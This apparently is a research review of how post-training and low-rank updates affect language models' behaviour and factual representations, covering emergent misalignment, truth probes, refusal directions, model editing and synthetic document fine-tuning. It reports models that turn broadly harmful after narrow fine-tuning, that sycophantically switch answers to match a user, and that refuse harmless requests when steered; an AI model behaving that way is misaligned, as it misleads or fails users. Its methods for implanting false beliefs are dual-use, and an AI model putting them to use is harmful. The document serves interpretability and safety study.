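The most damaging of these updates reduced the model to guessing, and we can estimate how small it was. Three passes over 2,251 questions in batches of 16 take about 420 steps, and the learning rate was 0.0001. If each step moved a weight by at most the learning rate, no weight moved by more than about 0.04, and the update to 100 weights had a norm of at most about 0.4. If the model's 1.28 billion weights have a root-mean-square size of 0.02, their combined norm is about 700, and the norm of the update was perhaps 0.06 percent of that.

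Training 4,096 random weights for the same number of steps improved the model. The updates to the 4,096 largest weights had the same size limit, so the difference must come mainly from which weights moved and how. Subramanian and colleagues used the same learning rate in all runs, and a lower one might have prevented the collapse.

### Rank-one adapters that change behaviour broadly

Deleting a super weight breaks a model, but a rank-one update can leave a model fluent while changing its behavior on many subjects. The main evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to write insecure code gave harmful answers to unrelated questions.

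*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) summarises two 2025 studies that looked for the cause in the weights and activations. Turner and colleagues produced the effect with a single rank-one LoRA adapter and reported a sharp transition during training. Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned in different ways develop similar internal directions for misaligned behaviour.

Rao and colleagues repeated the rank-one experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They trained the adapter on risky financial advice, then asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, above 50 for coherence. The share of misaligned answers rose sharply soon after this training began, as it did with rank-32 adapters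 on all the matrices.

They also found that the effect is sensitive to superficial features of the data. Training on about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to remove the misalignment, and it did not return when they trained the model on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, retraining on risky advice could make the model misaligned again. The adapter's direction turned abruptly during the first phase of training, as Turner and colleagues had reported, but not in the later phases, so this turn does not reliably indicate a change in behaviour. The model also showed no strong sign of misalignment on StrongREJECT, a test of whether models go along with harmful requests.

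A higher rank doesn't necessarily make the behavioural change broader. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) varied the rank of adapters trained on insecure code. In the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, broad misalignment was most common at rank 1. As the rank rose, it became less common, while the narrow habit of writing insecure code became more common. Full fine-tuning produced no broad misalignment. The paper suggests that a rank-one adapter has too little freedom to learn the narrow skill separately, so training uses a misaligned persona already present in the model instead.

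This pattern may be specific to that model and dataset. In smaller Qwen2.5 models, including the 7-billion-parameter one, broad misalignment stayed at or below about 2 percent at every rank. Rao and colleagues saw strong effects at rank 32 with a different model and dataset.

A rank-one adapter isn't necessarily small, either. Rao and colleagues set the constant α to 256, so their update was 256 times the product of the two thin matrices. This makes their result better evidence about low rank than about small size. If the adapter works by activating an existing persona, it changes the model's behavior broadly, but the model might still represent the same facts as before and give bad advice anyway.

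### Large changes that do nothing

A model's weights can also change almost completely while its function stays exactly the same. For example, reordering the hidden units in an MLP, along with their weights, doesn't change the output, because the layer adds up the units' contributions.

When Wang shuffled all 8,960 MLP neurons in one layer of the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model, the outputs changed by at most 0.0000095. But the average cosine similarity between that layer's MLP matrices and those of the instruct model fell from about 1.000 to 0.002, about as low as for two unrelated matrices.

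Attention units are grouped into heads, whose order doesn't matter either. Shuffling the heads in one layer of each of three models reduced the average cosine of the attention matrices from at least 0.999 to between 0.07 and 0.15.

Another harmless edit barely changes the cosine. A model multiplies each activation by a stored number before applying the attention matrices. Wang multiplied these numbers by random factors between 0.5 and 2 and divided the matching columns of the attention matrices by the same factors, which leaves the layer's function unchanged. The cosine stayed between 0.94 and 0.97, but the distance between the matrices grew by a factor of 7 to 23. If Wang's symmetric ratio is about half the usual one, the new distances are 17 to 31 percent, more than the average for any of the eight instruct models.

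### What norm and rank can rule out

The norm of an update limits how much it can change a layer's output. Even if the whole update acts on a single input direction, the change is at most ε√d times the average output length. At a width of 4,096, this limit reaches 100 percent when ε is 1/64, or about 1.6 percent. Most of the instruct models that Wang and Altaf measured had larger updates than that, so the norm alone doesn't rule out a 100 percent change in a layer's output for some input.

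The ceiling is more useful for reinforcement learning, where a relative update size of 0.1 percent puts it at about 6 percent per layer. If the changes in 32 layers all pointed the same way, they could still add up to 36 percent of the running total. Researchers could get a lower ceiling from the update's largest singular value, which they already compute when they measure stable rank. Even that ceiling assumes an original output of average length, and it doesn't account for later layers that react strongly to a small change, as they do when a super weight is missing.

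A low-rank update leaves a layer's output unchanged for inputs perpendicular to the few input directions it acts on. Full fine-tuning doesn't produce low-rank updates. LoRA does, but real inputs combine many directions and usually overlap at least slightly with those few, so the layer's output usually still changes.

A more direct test would be to run real text through the base model and compare the lengths of ΔWx and Wx at each position. This accounts for direction, which norm and rank ignore, and would show which inputs a small update affects strongly.

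## Do a model's representations of facts survive post-training?

A model's representations of simple, familiar facts mostly survive post-training. Base models and their post-trained versions retrieve such facts at similar places in the network, and a truth direction found in the base model still separates true statements from false ones in the post-trained model. But post-training also creates new ways of encoding facts the model already knew, and it moves the representations of some kinds of falsehood away from those of others. The size of the weight update poorly predicts which representations will change.

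### Tracing where a fact enters the answer

Du and colleagues compared the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 with the activations of their instruct versions and of versions post-trained with SFT only.

One of their methods is causal tracing, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to find out which of them determine the answer. It needs pairs of statements that differ only in their subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". The prompt shows four other statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, then one statement from the pair, then the words "This statement is:". The method takes three runs:

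1. Run the model on the true statement and save the activations at every layer and position.
2. Run it on the false statement and save those as well.
3. Run it on the false statement again, but at one layer and one position, overwrite the activations with those from the true statement.

Researchers call the overwriting "patching". If patching one place turns the answer from FALSE to TRUE, the activations there carry information that decides the answer. Du and colleagues measured the result of each patch as

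```
log( P(TRUE) / P(FALSE) )
```

They repeated this for every layer and position and averaged the results over all pairs in a dataset to map where the facts matter.

They made maps for seven datasets. Four cover which countries cities are in and what Spanish words mean, with a plain and a negated dataset for each topic. Two contain comparisons of numbers, and the last contains facts from SFT data. Patches had a strong effect at the subject, the object and the final position of the prompt. The correlation between the maps of the base and post-trained models was 0.979 to 0.998 for Llama and, with one exception, 0.968 to 0.999 for Mistral.

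The exception was Mistral's SFT version on negated Spanish statements, where the correlation was −0.08. That model gave TRUE an average probability of 78 percent even for false statements, so almost any patch seemed to work and the map was uninformative.

These correlations probably make the models look more alike than they are, because the method guarantees some of the agreement. The two statements in a pair have the same words before the subject, so patching those positions can't change anything in any model. Patching the final position in the last layer just replaces the answer. Du and colleagues also set the weaker half of each map's range to zero before comparing the maps, which leaves large areas of both blank. They compared only models within a family, so their results don't show how much agreement to expect between unrelated models such as Llama and Mistral. Even within a family,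 the strength of a patch at a single place differed by up to half of the scale.

The maps are also averages. Llama's map for cities combines 238 pairs, so it would barely change if post-training altered how the model retrieves one of them.

To check whether post-training mainly affects the facts that appear in its own data, Du and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract 100 facts from the SFT data and write a false version of each. The maps again correlated at about 0.997 or more in all four comparisons. But the base models almost certainly knew these facts already, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The check therefore shows that repeating familiar facts in training barely changes the maps, but it did not test what happens when the training data contradicts what the model learned before.

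### Old activations work in the new model, but not always the reverse

Du and colleagues then patched between models, copying the base model's activations on a true statement into the post-trained model as it processed the false one. This almost always changed the post-trained model's answer. Patching from the post-trained model into the base model often failed to change the answer.

They conclude that the base model's representations of facts still work after post-training, which also adds new representations that the base model cannot use. The new representations are different encodings of facts that both models have learned, so they need not contain any new knowledge.

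Some of the failures may have little to do with facts. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that activations are larger in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B than in its base model. If the same is true of Llama and Mistral, a patch from the assistant could disturb the base model just by being too large. Du and colleagues present the cross-model results as heat maps without a success rate, so it is hard to tell how often the reverse patches failed or by how much.

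Still, the result is evidence against the strictest version of the claim that post-training is shallow, because the network has added to the old representations, even though they remain usable.

### A truth direction from the base model still works

Causal tracing finds the places that matter for an answer. A truth probe uses a truth direction, the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, to classify new statements. With only two activations per statement and made-up numbers, the calculation looks like this:

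```
average over true statements     =  ( 1,  0.2)
average over false statements    =  (-1, -0.2)
truth direction (the difference) =  ( 2,  0.4)

activations for a new statement  =  (0.8, -0.5)
score  =  2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × (-0.5) =  1.4
estimated P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(-1.4)) = 0.80
```

The real probes used activations from layer 12 of Llama or layer 13 of Mistral, at the last position of the statement. Du and colleagues calculated each direction from five datasets and tested it on a sixth, so the probe could not succeed by learning the test topic. They then applied the base model's direction to the post-trained model's activations. The table shows each probe's accuracy, in percent.

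| Test statements | Llama: base probe on base | Llama: instruct probe on instruct | Llama: base probe on instruct | Mistral: base probe on base | Mistral: instruct probe on instruct | Mistral: base probe on instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1 | 94.7 | 95.9 | 93.8 | 95.9 | 95.8 |
| Spanish words | 97.2 | 95.2 | 98.9 | 83.7 | 84.1 | 88.8 |
| Inventors' countries | 92.7 | 88.7 | 92.2 | 91.1 | 87.9 | 90.2 |
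| Classes of animals | 97.2 | 98.8 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 99.1 | 98.9 |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 | 75.2 | 79.9 | 84.2 |
| Scientific facts | 77.1 | 82.5 | 80.9 | 75.1 | 76.1 | 76.3 |

On the instruct models, the base probe was at most 2.3 points worse than the instruct model's own probe, and the two largest gaps were cases where the base probe was better, by 3.8 and 4.7 points. On Llama's SFT version, the base probe and the model's own probe were within 2.2 points of each other. The base probes transferred about equally well in the Llama and Mistral families, although Llama's weights moved several times as far as Mistral's in Wang's measurements.

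The truth direction comes from pretraining, since probes don't find it in a network with random weights. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested four kinds of probe on statements about animals, using Llama-3.1-8B with its pretrained weights and with random ones. It measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing. The probes reached 1.0 in the pretrained network but only 0.50 to 0.58 in the random one.

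The truth direction can survive post-training even when the activations change. On statements about cities, a probe trained on Llama's base model was right 81 percent of the time in the base model and 96 percent of the time in the instruct model. Post-training made true and false statements easier to separate along the same direction.

Two probes with similar accuracies can still disagree about some facts. In Llama's instruct model, the two probes had error rates of 5.3 and 4.1 percent on a dataset of 1,496 city statements. If the test used all of them, the probes disagreed about at least 19 statements and perhaps as many as 141.

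Du and colleagues left Mistral's SFT version out of the table because its results were no better than guessing. That is unfortunate, since a model whose truth direction had broken down would be the most interesting case. The model probably doesn't lack the knowledge, because it did well on cities and on plain Spanish statements in the causal tracing experiment. But the tracing prompts included four worked examples, while the probes used bare statements, which may explain the difference.

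Du and colleagues also report high cosine similarities between the truth directions of Llama's base, SFT and instruct versions. This is weaker evidence than the transfer of the probes. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, point out that activations vary mostly along a few directions, and that a probe's other components hardly affect its scores. Their alternative weights each direction by how much the activations vary:

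```
ordinary cosine     =  a · b / ( |a| |b| )
weighted cosine     =  aᵀΣb / ( √(aᵀΣa) √(bᵀΣb) )
```

Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Suppose the activations have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second. The probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0, but they rank statements in almost the same order, and their weighted cosine is 0.9998. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred, and the ordinary cosine explained 56 percent.

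### The same update preserved truth and changed refusal

Du and colleagues also tested whether the truth direction influences what the model writes. They added it to the activations while the model judged a false statement and subtracted it while the model judged a true one. They scored the intervention by the fraction of the possible change in P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) that it produced. For example, if this difference averages −0.8 for false statements and the intervention raises it to 0.6, the score is 1.4 / 1.8, or 0.78.

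On the six datasets, the base model's direction scored between 0.66 and 0.90 in Llama's instruct model, and the instruct model's own direction scored between 0.62 and 0.88. Their scores differed by at most 0.04, and Mistral gave similar results. When the base direction was applied to Llama's instruct model, the model labeled the statement that Paris is in France as false with a probability of 1.00.

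Du and colleagues repeated the procedure with refusal. A refusal direction is the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. In Llama, the base model's refusal direction had very little in common with those of the SFT and instruct versions. When they added the instruct model's own direction to its activations, it refused all 100 harmless requests, but with the base model's direction it refused only 8. For Gemma-2-9B, the counts were 75 and 9.

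In Llama, the truth direction survived post-training but the refusal direction did not, although both went through the same weight update. Any measure of the update's overall size or rank gives a single value for the whole update, so it could not be used to distinguish the two directions.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The truth probes used the same plain statements in every model, whereas the refusal experiment gave each model its own conversation format and took the activations from different positions. The base model also refused only 21 percent of harmful requests, so its refusal direction comes from a behaviour it rarely showed. That direction did work in Llama's SFT version, where it made the model refuse 85 percent of harmless requests. Du and colleagues suspect this was because the SFT version was easier to push into refusing.

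### One kind of falsehood moves away from the others

Ying and colleagues found that post-training changed how models represent truth. They tested models with up to 70 billion parameters on five types of true and false statements: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgements. In the chat version of Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one type worked well on the others.

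They also built a dataset of sycophantic answers. They asked a model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a made-up biography in which the user claims expertise and states an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the response as a sycophantic lie. For comparison, they used cases with the same question and biography in which the user stated a different answer and the model kept its original answer.

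Probes for definitions, empirical facts, logic and fiction recognised these lies fairly poorly in the base models and worse in the chat models. The AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and from 0.74 to 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter one. Qwen models showed the same trend. Ying and colleagues conclude that post-training makes models represent sycophantic lying less like other kinds of falsehood, and suggest that this could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models.

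The chat model still contains the information. A probe trained on the sycophantic answers scored above 0.95 in that model, and one trained on all the datasets did well on each. Post-training seems to change which direction represents this kind of falsehood, so a probe for ordinary facts doesn't detect it. This partly conflicts with the account from Du and colleagues, who tested only plain statements, not answers meant to please a user.

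Ying and colleagues take the model's first answer as its belief, but a user who claims a doctorate in mathematics might change that belief. The probe would then be right not to detect a lie. If post-training makes models defer more to experts, it could lower the AUROC without changing how they represent truth. The data may also differ between models, since each answer in the dataset is a model's own response.

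*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model's claims with its beliefs before and after RLHF, estimating the beliefs from multiple-choice answers instead of truth probes. It reports that RLHF greatly weakened the link between the two, with no comparable loss in the beliefs.

### Mostly the same features, used differently

Truth probes test for one distinction that researchers choose in advance, while sparse autoencoders can pick out many that nobody specified. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a long list of directions, called features, and reconstructs each set of activations as a sum of a few of them. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as Python code or mathematical expressions. If post-training has replaced the base model's features with others, an autoencoder trained on the base model should fail to reconstruct the assistant's activations.

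Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, found that a sparse autoencoder trained on a base model usually also works on the chat version. When they replaced the middle-layer activations of Mistral-7B's instruct version with the base autoencoder's reconstruction, the model predicted text almost as well as with an autoencoder trained on the instruct version. They found the same for a small Qwen model. They had to exclude a few unusually large activations, less than 1 percent of the total, which transferred badly.

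The transfer did fail for the first Gemma 2B model. They attribute this to an unusually large difference between its base and chat weights, which Wang measured at 61 percent. So a very large update can be a warning sign, even though you can tell little from the size of a typical one.

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on six pairs of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, at three depths in each. The share of the activations that the base autoencoder could not explain rose by about 5 percent when they switched from web text to chat text, and by another 2 to 3 percent when they switched from the base model to the chat model.

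They then looked at the positions where the two models' activations differed most, with a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13 to 17 percent of positions in ordinary web text. The base autoencoder still reconstructed the chat model's activations there, but with a different set of features. Each reconstruction uses 100 of the 65,536 available features. The number of shared features divided by the number active in either model was between 0.1 and 0.5, so the two models had roughly 18 to 67 of their 100 features in common.

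Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning creates few new features and mostly changes when existing ones become active, which they call feature drift. In Gemma 2 2B, the 64 features that responded most to harmful requests in the base model and the 64 that did so in the chat model had only 5 in common, but all 64 of the chat model's features already existed in the base autoencoder. This could explain how the refusal direction can change even if post-training reuses old concepts.

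Reusing old features does not guarantee that facts stay the same. If a model started activating its feature for France whenever a text mentioned Seattle, an autoencoder could still describe this perfectly with the base model's features, but the model would now be wrong about Seattle. These experiments only measure how well the base model's features describe the assistant's activations, so they could miss errors in how the assistant connects concepts.

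A crosscoder is a more direct way to look for new features. It is an autoencoder trained on two models at once, and it gives each feature one direction in the base model and another in the chat model. If the base direction shrinks to zero, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model. Minder and colleagues showed that the original version of this method wrongly labels many features as chat-only. Its training penalises the length of each direction, which can shrink a weak base direction to zero even though the base model uses it. It can also split one shared concept into two features, one for each model.

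In Gemma 2 2B, the original method found 3,176 features that seemed to belong only to the chat model, but most of them were also present in the base model. Training with an objective that limits how many features can be active, and does not directly penalize vector length, produced features that were mostly specific to the chat model. Many of these concern conversational behavior, such as refusing requests, answering questions about the model's own feelings, noticing missing information, or following a requested length. About 40 percent are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's.

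One of these features becomes active when the user states something false. This might be a new way of representing falsehood or an old one that post-training uses in a new situation, and Minder and colleagues say that a crosscoder can't distinguish the two. They also mostly studied the features specific to the chat model, although most factual knowledge is presumably in the shared ones. Even when they used all the features, the crosscoder accounted for only 59 percent of the effect that the difference between the two models' activations has on the output, averaged over whole answers.

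### Which weights carry the change?

All of these methods examine activations. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Weight Patching* that a part of the network may look important in activations because it collects or amplifies signals from earlier parts, while the ability itself is in other weights. This also applies to causal tracing. Its maps show where information is during a run, although Du and colleagues call them maps of where knowledge is stored. The weights that hold the information may be elsewhere.

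Sun and colleagues take a base model, replace the weights of one attention head or one MLP unit with those from the post-trained model, and run the original and modified models on the same prompt. They measure the effect by how similar the activations are to a direction that separates prompts with an instruction from the same prompts without it. Suppose this similarity is 0.2 in the base model, 0.7 in the post-trained model, and 0.3 in the base model with one head swapped. Swapping that head then restores 0.1 of the 0.5 difference, or 20 percent.

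They found candidate sources of the instruction-following signal in the early layers. Attention heads in the middle layers collect this signal and pass it on, and later parts of the model turn it into a response. Their experiments do not test the model's knowledge.

The distinction between attention and MLP weights matters more for facts, since the MLP matrices seem to store many of them. If post-training changed mainly attention, it could alter which facts a model retrieves without altering the stored associations. The overall percentages from Wang and Altaf average over both kinds of matrix, so they don't show which kind changed more. Even a larger or broader change in the MLP weights would not prove that any stored facts had changed. A more informative test would be to restore the base model's MLP weights in the assistant, one layer at a time, and check which facts it then processes differently.

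### Facts in the prompt are a separate matter

A model can also answer from facts the user has just given it. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) studied how models find such facts, using prompts like "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." When the question changes from what Alice eats to what Bob eats, the model's activations move in a direction that corresponds roughly to "the second fact", whatever the names are.

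The pattern appears in fourteen models, some of them base models. In a new list of four facts, adding this kind of direction made the instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B answer with the intended fact 84 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for Gemma and 36 percent for Llama. OLMo 2 7B has public pretraining checkpoints, which show that the organisation by order appeared early, within the first 42 billion tokens.

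Base and instruct models therefore seem to share this way of processing a prompt, which they learn in pretraining. But the experiments use invented facts given in the prompt, so they don't test whether post-training preserves facts learned in pretraining, such as facts about Paris.

### What does a truth probe read?

The best evidence that factual representations survive comes from truth probes, but these probes could be detecting familiarity instead of truth. In most of the simple statements that Du and colleagues used, the true version is also the more familiar one. For example, people write that Paris is in France far more often than that it is in China. A probe that detected only familiarity could therefore still classify most of these statements correctly. The probes were least accurate on the most varied dataset, the scientific facts, at 75 to 83 percent.

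Negated statements provide a partial check, because a statement like "The city of Paris is not in China" is true but isn't something people often write. Du and colleagues used negated statements in causal tracing, but none of the six datasets in their probe comparison consists of negated statements. Ying and colleagues report that earlier research found probes trained on positive statements can fail on negated ones, and that a later study solved this by using a two-dimensional representation of truth instead of a single direction.

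Instructions can also interfere with a probe's reading of truth. Ying and colleagues preceded true and false statements with an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. They labelled the false statements honest because those fitted the instruction. With these labels, a probe that tracks literal truth should score close to 0, and one that tracks what the instruction calls for should score close to 1. Probes trained on ordinary statements scored about 0.55, which fits neither.

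A probe may also find a direction that has little effect on the model's answers. Ying and colleagues steered Llama's 8-billion-parameter chat model along several truth directions while it answered 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one type of truth raised the odds of the correct answer over a wrong one by about 5 percent on average. The general direction, which detects every type, lowered them by about 7 percent. The effects were smallest where the model initially gave the wrong answer a higher probability.

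Du and colleagues got much stronger effects from steering, but their models had to answer TRUE or FALSE. The direction they steered along may partly control which word the model writes. Because the base and instruct models use the same two words, the direction could transfer perfectly between them even if the model's representations of some facts had changed.

Common misconceptions, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings bad luck, would make a harder test because they are familiar but false. If a base model's truth direction classified such statements as false both before and after post-training, familiarity could not explain the result.

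## Can a small or low-rank update change what a model treats as fact?

A low-rank update can change what a model treats as fact. A rank-one update to a single matrix can make a model give a new answer to a factual question, and a low-rank adapter can make it treat a whole invented story as true. There is much less evidence that ordinary post-training does this, although fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can make a model worse at recalling familiar ones.

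### Writing one fact into a matrix

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (rank-one model editing), which changes one fact at a time. ROME treats the last matrix of an MLP as a memory that stores values under keys. A key is the matrix's input activations at the end of a subject's name, such as "Space Needle". The value is the matrix's output, which later layers use to complete sentences about the subject.

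To move the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. Run the model on the name "Space Needle" after 50 short random texts, and average the activations that reach the matrix. This gives the key k.
2. Search for an output v that makes the model name Paris as the tower's location. A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that it still treats the subject as the same kind of thing.
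3. Change W so that it returns v for k, while disturbing its outputs for other keys as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution:

```
ΔW = (v - Wk) × (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ( (C⁻¹k)ᵀ k )
```

C, estimated from Wikipedia, describes which input directions are most common in ordinary text. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the update's effect along those directions. ΔW has rank one because it is a single column multiplied by a single row.

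Take the toy matrix with entries 10 and 0.2. Suppose the Space Needle's key is (0, 1), the output (0, 0.2) stands for Seattle, and (0.2, 0) stands for Paris. If text uses all input directions equally, C has no effect, and the formula gives:

```
W = | 10  0   |    ΔW = | 0   0.2 |    W + ΔW = | 10  0.2 |
    |  0  0.2 |         | 0  -0.2 |             |  0  0   |
```

The relative update size is only 2.8 percent, but the matrix now returns Paris instead of Seattle. Its output for (1, 0) is the same as before. For a similar landmark with the key (0.6, 0.8), the output changes from (6, 0.16) to (6.16, 0). The more a key overlaps with the edited one, the more its output changes.

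A ROME edit to GPT-2 XL changes one matrix of about 10 million weights, out of 1.5 billion in the model. Even if the update's norm were as large as the matrix's own, it would be only about 8 percent of the whole model's norm, assuming typical weights are about the same size everywhere. No one could tell from the update's relative size that the edited model places the Space Needle in Paris.

### How far an edit spreads

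Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of false statements, to test such edits. They checked whether the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, for both the original wording and paraphrases. They also checked whether the model still favored the old answer for similar subjects where it was correct. The table shows the percentage of cases with the desired result in GPT-2 XL.

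| Edit | New answer preferred | Also in paraphrases | Old answer preferred for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Limiting how far each weight could move protected facts about similar subjects, but the model then often failed to give the new fact when the prompt was reworded. ROME did well on both, so its advantage comes from the direction of the change.

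An edit can also change what a model writes when it isn't asked about the edited fact directly. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and had invented the first vaccine. The vaccine was not part of the edit, so the model had made up a plausible detail to fit the new profession. It still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy, as it had before.

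ROME's edits work in only one direction, however. Changing what the model says about the Space Needle does not change what it says about Seattle's most famous landmark. A single edit can also damage the model. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found that individual ROME edits raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, and in extreme cases to over a million. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, perplexity rose only from 9.46 to 9.59.

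A later method from Meng's group, MEMIT, edits many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers. When Holmov and colleagues used it to change 1,000 facts together, GPT-2 XL's perplexity rose only to 17.9. Each new fact can add one to the rank of a matrix's update, so 1,000 unrelated facts can produce an update of rank 1,000. But editing methods often fail to carry a change through to related facts. For example, if the Space Needle were in Paris, visitors would pay in euros and Seattle's skyline would look different.

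### The best place to edit is not where the fact seems to be

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. They added noise to the subject's name, then restored the original activations one place at a time. On average, the MLPs in the middle layers mattered most, and edits there also worked best.

This agreement disappears for individual facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and edited each one at several different layers. In layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. It should be positive if an edit has to overwrite a fact where the model stores it.

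The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to only 94.8 percent. ROME succeeded almost completely in every layer tested except the last, including layers where tracing found little sign of the fact.

Hase and colleagues tested whether a fact's location matters more when an edit erases or strengthens the fact than when it replaces it. Across several such variants and four editing methods, tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2 percent of the variation in editing success. They suggest that many layers could store a fact and some happen to, and that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute.

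If they are right, post-training could also change a model's answer about a fact without changing the weights that store it. Comparing only those weights before and after post-training would then miss the cause.

### The old fact often survives the edit

An edit that overrides a fact might leave the original in place. To test this, Holmov and colleagues trained a single mask to bring back the original answers for many different edits. The mask sets a fixed selection of the edited matrix's weights to zero. They then applied it to edits it had not been trained on.

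Across three models and two editing methods, the mask made the original answer more probable than the new one in 68 to 82 percent of the cases it wasn't trained on. For ROME on GPT-2 XL, the mask removed 10 percent of the matrix's weights to do this. The mask can't contain the answers to questions outside its training data, so the edited models must still have held those answers.

Holmov and colleagues think the edits work by writing an unusually strong signal that later attention layers focus on too much. GPT-2 XL assigned the answer an average probability of 0.045 for the original facts and 0.87 for facts inserted with ROME. When they applied the mask before editing, so that the edits could not use the masked weights, the success rate fell from 98 to 38 percent.

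Researchers can even recover the old facts without changing the weights. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, trained a prefix of 16 artificial word representations to put before each question. They trained it on 1,000 edited facts and tested it on 1,000 others. On average across three models and five editing methods, the prefix restored the original model's top prediction for 80 percent of the test facts. A prefix made of ordinary text restored 49 percent.

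The prefix may do more than undo edits, since the same approach also improved factual recall in unedited models by a relative 54 percent. Even so, most of the information must come from the edited model, because the prefix's sixteen vectors were trained on other facts and can't supply the correct answer to a new question.

Rank-one edits are therefore good evidence that a low-rank update can change the fact a model outputs, but weaker evidence that it can replace the underlying representation. Many of these edits may even be shallow by the strict definition, because the old association remains in the model but no longer appears in its output.

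### Implanting a whole story

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), a method that does much more than replace one answer. Researchers write a description of a world in which a false claim is true, including the claim's causes and consequences. A language model turns this description into thousands of varied documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers then fine-tune another model to predict these documents, much as in pretraining.

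The main experiments implanted 24 false facts into Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, one at a time. Each run used 40,000 synthetic documents, or about 20 million tokens, and 40,000 ordinary web pages. The runs trained LoRA adapters of rank 64, so the updates were low-rank by design.

They measured what they call belief depth in three ways:

- **Generality** is whether the model uses the false fact when a task only indirectly depends on it. A model trained to treat 450°F as the normal temperature for baking cakes might have to write code for a smart oven, or estimate how much a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment.
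- **Robustness** is whether the model keeps to the claim under challenge. The researchers told it that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text that repeated the claim, and had a second model argue against it over four turns.
- **Internal representation** is whether truth probes classify the false claim as true and the correct one as false.

Models fine-tuned with SDF did well on all three, except when the claim contradicted very basic knowledge. They used the false facts in practical tasks and in estimates several steps removed from the claim. Many also defended them in debate. Asking a Qwen reasoning model to think longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, did not consistently weaken the implanted facts.

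For comparison, the researchers tried to produce the same belief with a persuasive system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation). This worked about as well for indirect tasks, but the model often abandoned the claim when challenged. They also tried AlphaEdit, a more recent direct editing method, after breaking each story into single-sentence facts. It performed poorly on nearly everything, and making more edits per fact did not help. AlphaEdit is designed to swap one short phrase for another, so a long story put it at a disadvantage, but the result still suggests that many separate edits instill a belief less well than coherent training does.

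Models trained on paraphrases of a single description did about as well on direct questions as models trained on many kinds of documents, but were much worse at applying the false fact elsewhere.

### Do the activations mark the claim as true?

Ordinary truth probes classified most of the implanted facts as true, but they did the same for facts given in a system prompt. A prompt changes no weights, and it was easy to get the prompted models to drop those claims. So a probe reading that changes from false to true is weak evidence that a model's stored knowledge has changed.

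Slocum and colleagues designed a harder test for this reason. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 more facts to the test that they hadn't trained the model on. They trained probes to separate false statements from true ones on 59 of these topics and tested them on the remaining one. Because some of the implanted facts were true, a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising the style of synthetic documents.

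| Kind of false fact | Example | Could the probes identify it as false? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
| Event covered by the training data | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Not for three of five facts |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
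| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

The model trained on the gravity claim used the false law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as wrong when asked to criticise a text. It seems to have kept the correct knowledge as well.

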